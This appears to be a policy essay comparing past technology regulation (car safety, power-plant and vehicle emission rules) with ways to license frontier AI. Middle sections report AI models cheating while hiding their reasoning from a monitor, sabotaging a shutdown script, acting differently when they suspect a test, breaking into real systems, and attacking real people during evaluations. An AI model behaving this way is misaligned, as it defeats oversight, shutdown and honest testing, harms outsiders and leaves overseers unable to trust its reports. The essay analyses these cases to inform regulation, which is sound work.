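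The agency had little evidence about how drivers would react. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) found only one study the agency had funded beforehand, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips in cars with the interlock and on about half of trips in cars with only a buzzer and a light, a difference too small to be statistically significant. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. Few people bother to disable a device in a rented car, so the study was bound to miss much of the tampering that would occur in privately owned cars.

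The interlock increased belt use at first. In a later survey of six areas, 59% of drivers in 1974 models with interlocks wore belts, against 28% in 1973 models with buzzers. Then many owners disconnected it. The National Academies note that belts were clumsy and the sensors unreliable, and drivers complained to their representatives. In 1974, about a year after the requirement took effect, Congress barred the agency from requiring interlocks or any warning buzzer that lasted longer than eight seconds.

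The rule that replaced it shows how long a bad design mandate can last. The agency required a reminder lasting four to eight seconds, but the Transportation Research Board could find no empirical basis for that figure. When the agency tested the reminder on rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1% of drivers with it wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without it. That result came out in 1976, but the reminder was still the federal standard in 2004, and Congress didn't lift its ban on requiring longer warnings until 2012.

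### The power-plant rule that required scrubbers

Burning coal produces sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. From 1971, a new power plant could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of it for every million British thermal units of heat in the coal it burned. The owner could install a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas, or buy low-sulphur coal. Much of that coal lay in the West, so eastern mining companies stood to lose customers.

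After Congress amended the law in 1977, EPA issued a rule in 1979 that also required new plants to remove a percentage of their sulphur dioxide. According to Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001), a plant had to remove 90% if it emitted up to 1.2 pounds, or 70% if it emitted less than 0.6 pounds. In practice, new plants had to install scrubbers to comply.

Because the rule required percentage reductions, one plant could comply while another with the same emissions broke it. A plant burning very dirty coal that would emit 10 pounds untreated could comply by scrubbing out 90% and emitting 1 pound, but a plant burning clean coal that emitted 1 pound without treatment would break the rule.

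Popp writes that the requirement was intended to protect the jobs of miners in high-sulphur coal states. In *Beyond the New Deal* (1980), Bruce Ackerman, a legal scholar, and William Hassler described how eastern coal companies and environmental groups came to support the same policy. EPA's planning staff had favoured lowering the ceiling to 0.55 pounds and letting each plant choose its method, which they expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars less than 90% scrubbing everywhere and to produce lower national emissions. Utilities challenged the final rule as too strict and environmental groups challenged it as too lax, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981).

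The design mandate for scrubbers did not stop innovation, but it led inventors to work only on reducing cost. Popp compared scrubber patents with the records of individual power plants and found that patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not increase the share of sulphur dioxide they removed. A plant gained nothing by removing 95% when the rule required 90%. In 1990 Congress switched to tradable emission allowances, so a plant that cut more could sell the allowances it didn't need, and patents from the 1990s did improve removal. The total number of patents was higher before the switch.

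Once plant owners could choose how to reduce emissions, many switched fuel instead of installing scrubbers. In 1995, the first year in which the new law required allowances, about 55% of the reductions came from switching fuel and 45% from scrubbers. Those plants were mostly older ones that the 1979 rule had never covered, so the figures don't show exactly what owners of new plants would have done. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) suggests that strict rules for new plants alone could also lead owners to keep old, dirty plants running longer.

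### Safeguards that an AI rule could name

A design mandate is a good choice when companies already use the safeguard in normal operation and good evidence shows that it reduces the harm. The 1990 air-toxics floors met the first condition because they were based on working plants. The interlock did not meet it, and the agency learned how drivers would treat the device only after requiring it in every new car. Scrubbers were already in use and removed sulphur dioxide, but the 1979 rule excluded a cheaper method that could have done the same job. A clause accepting any substitute proven equally effective would have avoided that.

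For AI, the evidence condition is harder to meet. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the field lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Even so, Congress could name at least five safeguards today, instead of leaving the choice to each company as the White House accord does.

| Safeguard | What a rule could require | How an inspector could check |
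|---|---|---|
| Secured model weights | Two people must approve access to the files that make up a trained model, and outgoing data has a speed limit | Hire a team to try to steal a dummy file |
| Isolated test environments | Machines used for dangerous tests have no route to the internet | Try to reach an outside address from inside |
| Monitoring of agents | A person or second system watches what a model does and can stop it | Plant forbidden actions and count how many the monitor catches |
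| Output filters | Software blocks answers on listed subjects, such as making pathogens | Attempt to get past the filter |
| A working shutdown | Staff can halt every running copy of a model | Hold a timed drill |

Securing the weights is the safeguard most like a scrubber, because the methods come from ordinary computer security. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a package of controls, including two-person approval and a cap on the rate of outgoing data. The cap works because the files are so large. Copying a one-terabyte model at one megabyte a second would take a thief more than 11 days, which gives staff time to notice. Anthropic did not expect the package to stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders. The research organisation RAND had concluded in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that protection against the most capable states would take years of further investment. A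 mandate could therefore bring every developer up to a decent standard of protection against criminals, but Congress shouldn't assume it would stop foreign intelligence services.

Filters are better supported by test results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reported that filtering a model's inputs and outputs cut the success rate of automated attempts to extract forbidden information from 86% to 4.4%. The tested version used about 24% more computation. In a public challenge soon afterwards, four people got through all eight levels. Filters are worth requiring because they make misuse harder, but a determined person may need to get past them only once. They also offer little protection when anyone can download the model, since users can run it without them.

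Monitoring can be effective, but the way a model is trained can easily undermine it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), used one model to watch another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's written reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions. But when the researchers trained the monitored model to avoid incriminating reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A developer could meet a rule that only required a monitor both before and after such training. A useful rule would also have to restrict how developers train the monitored models, and that restriction might need rewriting whenever training methods change.

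The evidence on shutdown is thinner. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, and in 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown script anyway. The test was artificial and the model is now old, but the result does suggest that a mandated switch should cut off power or network access from outside, so that it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Such a switch still wouldn't stop a copy running on somebody else's computers.

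A safeguard with a good record in one setting may not work in another. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX 8. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots weren't told about, and fatal crashes followed. The paper argues that filters and guardrails are components, while safety depends on how the whole system of people and machines behaves. A filter that works well in a chatbot might miss a dangerous project that an agent has split into many harmless-looking steps.

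### Test machines that were still online

Isolating a test machine ought to be the easiest of the five safeguards to mandate, because engineers have known for decades how to keep a computer off the internet.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It later disclosed a fourth incident. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected, and neither Anthropic nor the partner company involved in the testing knew. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products, so preventing break-ins depended heavily on keeping the machines offline.

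A law requiring isolated test environments would not have prevented this by itself, because Anthropic believed that it already had them. An inspector who read the test plan would have believed so too. Reading the records afterwards wouldn't have helped much either. An auditor who picked 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six bad ones. Trying to open a web page from the test machine could have exposed the fault in minutes. The water test for boilers works the same way. For AI tests, somebody would have to repeat the check before each batch of runs, because a technician can change a network setting in seconds.

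Requiring isolation for every test would also prevent testers from learning how a model behaves on the real internet before its public release, which they sometimes need to know. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case from August in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it with internet access that was given deliberately. A sensible mandate would allow such tests, perhaps with a person watching and a list of permitted sites, but each exception gives the inspector more to check.

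### Borrowing the 1990 formula

A legislator who didn't want to choose safeguards one by one could adapt the Clean Air Act's approach and require every frontier developer to match the best practice in the industry. For existing plants in an industry with fewer than 30, the 1990 law bases the minimum standard on the average of the best five. Only about half a dozen American companies train frontier models, so that average would be close to the average of them all. The law's standard for new plants would suit AI better because it is based on the single best performer. If one company required two people to approve access to its weights, the others would have to do the same.

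Rules that name the safeguard would help most with companies that lag behind, and they would not require anyone to calculate the probability of a catastrophe. But partial progress is worth less here than it was with air pollution. Fewer people get cancer when factories release half as much benzene, but if a developer blocks half the ways of stealing its model, a capable thief may use one of the others.

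The second-stage review would therefore matter more for AI than it did for factories, and it would have to come much sooner because AI changes so much in eight years. As of December 2026, less than eight years had passed since OpenAI first released GPT-2.

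## Rules that set a result to be achieved

A rule-maker who does not know which safeguard is best can write a performance standard instead, but must then decide what to measure, how to test it and what counts as a pass. Under American rules for child-resistant medicine bottles, for example, up to 200 children aged between about three and a half and four get ten minutes to try to open the bottle. The bottle passes if at least 80% of them fail, and the manufacturer can use any cap that passes.

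Each of those decisions can be wrong. The measure does not count pills that a parent leaves on the table, and the pass mark allows a bottle that one child in five can open. A less obvious fault was that the test, which also checked whether adults could open the bottle, used only adults aged 18 to 45 until the 1990s. Many older people struggled with the caps and left them off, so visiting grandchildren could get at the pills. Regulators eventually changed the adult panel to people aged 50 to 70.

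### The crash dummy in the 1972 ruling

In the early 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required that by August 1975 new cars protect everyone inside without relying on fastened belts. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), the D.C. Circuit called this a performance standard, though manufacturers said only an air bag could meet it. In the main test, a car hit a fixed barrier at 30 miles per hour while instruments inside a dummy recorded the forces on its head and chest.

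Chrysler, Ford and others sued. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the agency could require this kind of protection, but ruled for the companies on one important point. The law said standards must be "objective", which the court took to mean that a test must be "capable of producing identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated".

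The dummy did not meet that definition. Its specifications allowed a very stiff neck or a very flexible one, and the choice changed the forces on the head. They also gave laboratories too much freedom in how they built the head and chest. Two laboratories could each follow the specifications, crash identical cars and get different results. The crash dummy subcommittee of the engineering society that wrote the specifications thought they should serve only as a guide.

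NHTSA admitted that its dummy specifications were incomplete but said they were the best available. It promised not to penalise a manufacturer if a difference between dummies was the only reason for a failed test. The Sixth Circuit objected that officials would then be deciding who had complied by their own judgement. It held that the agency could make companies invent a safety device, but not the instrument for measuring it as well. Judge William Miller dissented. He thought the industry could reasonably help develop the test and feared the ruling would postpone a promising device indefinitely.

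NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson afterwards that the dummy had become its main focus, and it adopted a better-specified one in 1973. Politics then caused a much longer delay. In June 1976 the Department of Transportation (1976) was still offering manufacturers three ways to comply and scheduling a hearing on what to do next. A later secretary imposed the requirement, the Reagan administration rescinded it, and the Supreme Court overturned the rescission in 1983. Congress required air bags in all new cars from the 1998 model year.

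The *Chrysler* ruling interpreted one statute, so it would not stop Congress from writing a vaguer standard for AI. But a developer facing penalties under the July FRONTIER Act's "acceptable levels" standard would have much the same complaint as the carmakers, because two competent examiners could test the same model and disagree about whether it complied.

### Air bags designed around an average man

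The carmakers had also argued that the dummy was a poor predictor of what would happen to a person. The court did not decide that point because it had already found the dummy inadequate. A better-specified dummy made the test repeatable, but a repeatable test can still predict human outcomes poorly.

The dummy represented an average-sized man, and in the most demanding test it wore no seat belt. This was reasonable when few Americans wore belts. But to stop an unbelted man before he hits the dashboard at 30 miles per hour, an air bag has to be large and inflate within about a twentieth of a second. A bag that forceful can kill someone sitting very close to it. Short drivers often sat close to the steering wheel, and a rear-facing infant seat in the front put a baby's head just in front of the passenger bag.

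NHTSA's investigators attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to air bags inflating in low-speed crashes that the victims would probably have survived otherwise. Most were passengers, and nearly all of those passengers were children. Many were unbelted or wrongly restrained. Using a statistical model, NHTSA estimates that frontal air bags saved 50,457 lives between 1987 and 2017. Even with a large error in either this estimate or the count of deaths, which came from individual investigations, air bags would have saved far more people than they killed.

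In 1997, Elisa Braver and colleagues estimated in the medical journal *JAMA* that passenger air bags reduced deaths among front-seat passengers overall but raised the risk of death for children under 10 by about a third in frontal crashes. Regulators could not detect this added risk to children with a standard that measured protection only for an average man.

In 1997 NHTSA let manufacturers replace the unbelted barrier crash with a gentler sled test, which allowed them to install less forceful air bags. The next year Congress required better protection for people of different sizes "while minimizing the risk to infants, children, and other occupants", according to an NHTSA notice about the resulting rule. The agency's proposal, *Motor vehicle safety standards*, included separate tests for infants, three-year-olds, six-year-olds and small adults. The final rule, issued in 2000, brought back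 the barrier crash at a lower speed and added dummies of different sizes. By then many parents had moved their children to the back seat, so the fall in deaths was not due entirely to the new bags.

NHTSA could correct the test because investigators could examine a crashed car and work out what had killed the child. With AI, an examiner might not learn which users or uses the test had left out. For example, a model could score well on single questions in English but behave much worse in another language, or when it works for hours as an agent. A regulator could add tests for both, as NHTSA added dummies, but only after someone had noticed the gap.

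### How outside testers caught Volkswagen

Carmakers built those air bags to pass a flawed test. Volkswagen built diesel cars that detected when they were being tested and behaved differently on the road.

American law limited Volkswagen's diesel cars to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. In the official test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software used signals such as the position of the steering wheel to detect the test, and ran the emissions controls fully while it lasted. On the road the software turned them down, and EPA said emissions reached as much as 40 times the limit. The law already banned such "defeat devices", but the laboratory test could not detect them.

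The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, discovered the problem while looking for evidence to show European regulators that American diesels were clean, as it expected them to be. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, was mostly within it. Both Volkswagens passed tests in a California government laboratory.

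The researchers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults until regulators refused to approve its 2016 models, then admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Since 2017 the European Union has required new models to pass a test on the road as well as one in the laboratory.

The outsiders did not need Volkswagen's cooperation, because they could borrow or rent the cars and measure on a motorway the same gas that regulators measured in a laboratory. Outsiders can also test a released AI model, but the developer usually holds the records of how it behaves for other users. They cannot test a model that is still used only inside the company.

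### Models that consider whether they are in a test

AI models can often tell that they may be in a test, without being programmed to. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, concludes that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than expected.

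Other developers' models can also detect safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Neo Research had found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Counting models' written remarks about being tested may understate how often they recognize a test, since Anthropic says that its earlier model Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words.

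A model that considers the possibility of a test has not necessarily changed its behaviour. But if it has, a pass mark can be badly misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of the tasks that it takes for tests, and suppose it takes 96% of an examiner's runs for tests. The examiner would see

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.36%

If the limit were 2%, the model would get its permit even though its failure rate in real use was five times that. These failure rates are invented, and AISI's 96% covers runs in which the model only considered the possibility, so the real distortion could be far smaller.

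Tests could also make a model look less safe than it is in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed its scores substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. If this holds generally, a regulator could refuse permits to models that behave acceptably in use, and could not fix the problem by applying a standard correction to every score.

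More worryingly, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs on one task. The rate was 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rates were 57% and 53%. The post describes a couple of days' work and calls the results tentative.

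In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse. Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests that followed a security incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The two explanations are better training and awareness of the test. A licensing officer who had only the scores could not choose between them.

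Bad results are easier to interpret. In that incident, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task AISI had set. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The report recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. A permit rule could follow this advice by blocking a release when a model fails a test, without guaranteeing approval when it passes.

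Developers also have something like a road test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and internal use, and running fixed tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the research group's agreement in November to send staff to OpenAI for six weeks to check how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. This is a useful step, but it depends on OpenAI's consent, whereas a licensing law could give assessors a legal right to that access.

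### Crash tests and AI benchmarks

Even if a model behaved identically in tests and in use, an examiner would still have to generalise from the cases she tried to the ones she did not. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is possible for cars but not for AI. Engineers know what determines the outcome of a crash, such as the speed and the car's construction, so they can expect a car that protects its occupants at 100 kilometres an hour to do so at 60. Nobody has a comparable theory of which features of a request cause an AI model to refuse it, so a refusal in one test is weak evidence that the model would refuse a slightly different request.

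To show this, the researchers took 160 dangerous requests from an existing safety benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways, changing details such as punctuation and capital letters but not the meaning. They gave all 3,200 versions to 11 models and had another AI model judge the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% depending on the wording, and for one it varied by 20%. A company could pass or fail depending on how the examiner formatted the questions. The models were small or medium-sized, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and are now old. Somebody should repeat the experiment on current frontier models before a legislator relies on those percentages.

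Crash tests can also miss dangers, so the contrast between cars and AI is slightly overstated. The children killed by air bags died in low-speed crashes, in cars that had passed a test at 30 miles per hour. Engineers could use physics to predict what a slower crash would do to the man represented in the test, but the test did not show what the air bag would do to a child sitting close to it. Physics did allow them to explain the deaths and design a better test. An AI developer that discovers a strange failure often cannot explain it, and may fix it for the requests it knows about but not for similar ones.

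Stanovsky and colleagues would stop basing approval on benchmarks. They want human oversight for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, and user warnings for low-risk ones. This is sensible for a hospital system with a defined job, but harder to apply to a frontier model, which a company may sell both for writing emails and for running a computer network.

### The reply from statistical certification

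*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to certify AI without a theory of how it works. It separates the political decision from the technical one. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the certificate covers. Then an examiner samples from that range and calculates an upper limit on the true failure rate. The system passes if that limit is no higher than the acceptable rate. This would at least force governments to state an acceptable failure rate, which current AI laws leave out.

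One method can estimate the risk of failures that never occur in the sample. To test a car's emergency braking system, an examiner would repeatedly add small random changes, such as glare, to a photograph of a pedestrian. Each time, she would record how confident the system was in the wrong answer it rated most likely. If those scores follow a bell curve, she can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer.

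For language models given text with random typing errors, the scores often do not follow a bell curve, which voids the formal guarantee. The method also covers only the stated range of inputs and excludes deliberate attacks. Levy and Perl acknowledge these limits and add that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

Their target for the braking system, borrowed from aviation, is one failure in a billion hours. When researchers checked the method against exact answers on small neural networks, its estimates were within 1%. That accuracy is impressive for ordinary error rates but says little about one in a billion. The proposal also uses a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, to limit the sampling error. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the formula requires

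ln(100) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs

At a million inputs a second, the test would take about 73,000 years.

### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

A simpler bound needs far fewer trials, provided that the system never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound, the examiner finds the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

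(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but 3,000 trials cannot show that.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 a day |
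| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 a day |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 a day |
| 1.1 billion | about 1 in 365 million | 1 a year |

A chatbot that gives 1,000 rude answers a day might be tolerable, but one that gives usable instructions for a biological weapon even once a year might not be. Most uses of a chatbot have nothing to do with weapons, so an examiner would apply the bound on the failure rate to dangerous requests alone and multiply it by her estimate of the number of those requests.

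The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent, but many AI tests consist of a few situations reworded many times. If an examiner used the 3,200 requests from *Beyond Benchmarks* and saw no failures, the bound would be about 0.09%. But those requests were reworded from only 160 originals. If all 20 versions of a request always got the same response, the examiner would in effect have only 160 trials, and the bound would be about 1.9%. Wording does affect responses, so the correct bound is somewhere between the two.

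The trials must also resemble real use. For a chatbot that answers customers' questions about train times, an examiner could draw a random sample from last month's questions. No such record exists for a new frontier model, and users soon find uses for it that the developer did not expect. Trials are even less representative when somebody is trying to cause a failure. If each different request had an independent 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, a person who tried 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and could then share the request that worked.

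Someone also has to recognise each failure. If the judge, human or machine, misses half of them, 3,000 apparently clean trials support a bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, and a judge may be especially likely to miss a disguised failure. Finally, the model must stay the same after the test and behave the same way in use. Developers update their models and connect them to new tools, and the evidence on test awareness casts doubt on whether behaviour in tests carries over to use. A regulator can require fresh tests after an update, but more trials will not correct for a model that acts differently when it suspects it is being tested.

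Testing is still useful. A single clear failure in 3,000 trials can justify refusing a permit, and the bound is informative for common, easily recognised failures in a narrow product. The bound is least useful for rare catastrophes, which most proposals for licensing frontier AI aim to prevent. Medical regulators have a related difficulty when they approve a drug based on a surrogate measure such as a blood test.

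### China's pass marks for public chatbots

China already runs an AI permit system with numerical pass marks. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By the end of 2024, the national internet regulator had registered 302 services.

China's cybersecurity standards committee set out the tests in a technical document in February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, and the government issued a national standard on the same subject in 2025. The 2024 document includes these pass marks:

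| What the assessor counts | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data without illegal or harmful content, as judged by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% |
| Acceptable answers to questions covering 31 listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions that the chatbot should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions that the chatbot should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |

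The last line stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Congress made a similar correction to American air-bag law in 1998, when it asked for a single rule that would both improve protection and reduce the danger from the bags.

A company can assess itself or hire someone else to do it, but officials also run their own tests. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials put batches of questions to the models. An employee at one company told the newspaper that the company had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. So the system is less predictable than it appears from the published numbers, and the carmakers' complaint in *Chrysler* would apply to the unpublished part.

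Most of the 31 risks concern what a chatbot says. They include content that threatens state power or national unity, discrimination, breaches of business ethics, and violations of privacy and other personal rights. Levy and Perl observe that China classifies risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse, while the European Union focuses on individual rights. An official can usually tell whether an answer breaks such a rule by reading it, so this kind of harm is much easier to test for than an AI system's escape from control. The government can also tolerate some mistakes. A chatbot that answered 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse would still pass.

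That tolerance would be far too high for instructions on making a biological weapon. The 2024 document mentions weapons, malicious software and AI that deceives people or copies itself as risks that companies should watch, but it sets no pass mark for any of them. The registration rules do not apply to systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they would not yet have required an examination of a model that broke out of its developer's test environment before release.

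## Rules that demand safeguards not yet invented

A performance standard normally requires something that at least one company already knows how to do. A technology-forcing rule requires a result that no available technology can yet achieve, and gives companies a deadline for achieving it. Such a rule is tempting for frontier AI because a legislator could demand reliable safeguards without knowing what they will be.

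A rule that demands a safeguard not yet invented has a target, a deadline, a penalty for missing it, and usually some way for a regulator to grant more time. The penalty and the extra time are hard to balance. If delays are easy to get, a company may gain more by paying lawyers to seek them than by paying engineers to develop the safeguard. If no delay is possible and nobody invents the safeguard in time, the regulator must either shut down an industry or not enforce the law.

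### The 90% cuts in the 1970 Clean Air Act

American carmakers made slow progress in reducing exhaust fumes in the 1960s, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest for conspiring to delay emission controls. In December 1970 Congress required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than 1970 models were allowed to. The 1976 models had to cut nitrogen oxides by 90% from 1971 levels. Congress based these figures on what public health required, not on what engineers could do at the time.

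Cars had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. Manufacturers faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that exceeded them, more than the price of most new cars.

Congress also provided what Senator Howard Baker called a "realistic escape hatch". The EPA could postpone the 1975 limits once, for one year, and any longer delay would take an Act of Congress. To get the extra year, a company had to show that it had tried in good faith and that the technology was not available. The delay also had to be essential to the public interest, and the National Academy of Sciences must not have found, in its continuing study, that the technology existed.

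### A court compares two kinds of mistake

Five manufacturers asked for the extra year in spring 1972. William Ruckelshaus, the head of EPA, had data on 500 test vehicles. Only one car had met both limits, and nobody had driven any of them for 50,000 miles with a complete set of the planned controls. He refused the requests anyway, because EPA's calculations suggested that the companies could probably comply by 1975. The calculations used this formula:

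emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

To predict how hydrocarbon emissions from Ford's cars would change with age, EPA multiplied them by an average factor of 0.8, which meant that the cars would get cleaner. The National Academy of Sciences used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.3 grams a mile at 4,000 miles would later emit 0.24 grams with EPA's factor and 0.75 with the Academy's, against a limit of 0.41.

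In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit told EPA to reconsider. The judges agreed that EPA could predict progress instead of waiting for a finished product. But the agency had to show that its method of prediction was reliable, and it had never explained why Ford's controls would not deteriorate.

The court also compared the harm that the two possible mistakes could cause. An unnecessary one-year delay would do little harm, because 1974 models already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. Unjustifiably refusing a delay could leave companies with no legal cars to sell. Nobody expected EPA to let that happen when about one American job in seven depended on car production. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, had said he expected Congress to act if the industry faced a shutdown.

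The judges thought that if one of the big three carmakers couldn't comply in 1975, EPA would probably relax the limits at the last minute to whatever the slowest company could manage. That would hurt Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors. Cleaner cars of that period accelerated worse and stalled more often, so Ford would have spent money making its cars less pleasant to drive than its rival's.

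### The catalytic converter and the missed deadlines

Ruckelshaus granted the extra year in April 1973, but he set interim limits at about half the 1974 levels. Almost every manufacturer met them by fitting a catalytic converter to its 1975 models. A converter passes exhaust gas over a surface coated with a metal such as platinum, where carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead ruins the coating, so EPA also had to make oil companies sell unleaded petrol.

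EPA granted another delay in 1975 after tests suggested that converters were emitting sulphuric acid, and Congress set a later timetable in 1977. The dates below come from *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004).

| Pollutant | Federal limit for 1970 models (grams per mile) | Original target | Original deadline | Model year when the target took effect |
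|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 4.1 | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 34 | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | None | 0.4 | 1976 | 1994 |

Even these dates are slightly too early, since EPA let about a third of petrol cars exceed the carbon monoxide limit in 1981 and 1982. Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove because they required a three-way converter, which works only if a sensor and a computer keep the mixture of air and fuel within a narrow range. Congress loosened the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram for 1981, and the original limit took effect 13 years later.

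The law's standards were therefore met 5 to 18 years late. The law still cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions to a tenth of the 1970 limits within about a decade. Chen and colleagues collected estimates that put the cost of emission controls at $875 to $1,350 per 1981 car, in 2002 dollars. They also found that regulators' cost forecasts tended to be too low, and that the industry's were too high by a wider margin.

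### How much of this the law caused

Eugene Houdry, a French-born engineer, patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, but leaded petrol made it useless and no carmaker had a reason to fit it. When Congress later forced companies to develop and install the device, engineers already understood its basic chemistry. According to *Radical Technology-Forcing*, a law review article, companies met most early pollution standards in a similar way, by adding existing equipment at the end of the pipe.

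Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared the quick adoption of the catalytic converter with the long delay over air bags, which the government tried to force on the same companies at about the same time. They attribute the difference to politics and procedure rather than cost or complexity: carmakers needed an Act of Congress to put off the emission limits for long, whereas the safety agency could postpone its own air bag rule, so it was worth lobbying.

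Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, thought this account paid too little attention to the technology. They counted 2,108 patents on car emission controls from 1968 to 1998 and checked whether patenting rose with the cost of complying. It did for air bags, but they found no significant link for emission controls. However, allowing for the general trend in car patents, inventors patented more emission controls in the 1970s and 1990s, when limits were tightening, than in the 1980s, when limits hardly changed. Patenting also tended to peak one to three years before a new limit took effect.

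Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the law drove invention. The timing fits, but a high count in a given year could also reflect other changes that year, such as in the price of petrol or electronics. The comparison with air bags is better evidence that the law got the devices onto cars much sooner than the market would have.

### California's zero-emission mandate

In 1990 California tried to force a much bigger change. Its Air Resources Board required that 2% of the cars the largest manufacturers sold in the state in 1998 have no exhaust emissions, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice this meant battery-powered cars, and the batteries of the time were heavy and expensive and gave a car a range of perhaps 100 miles.

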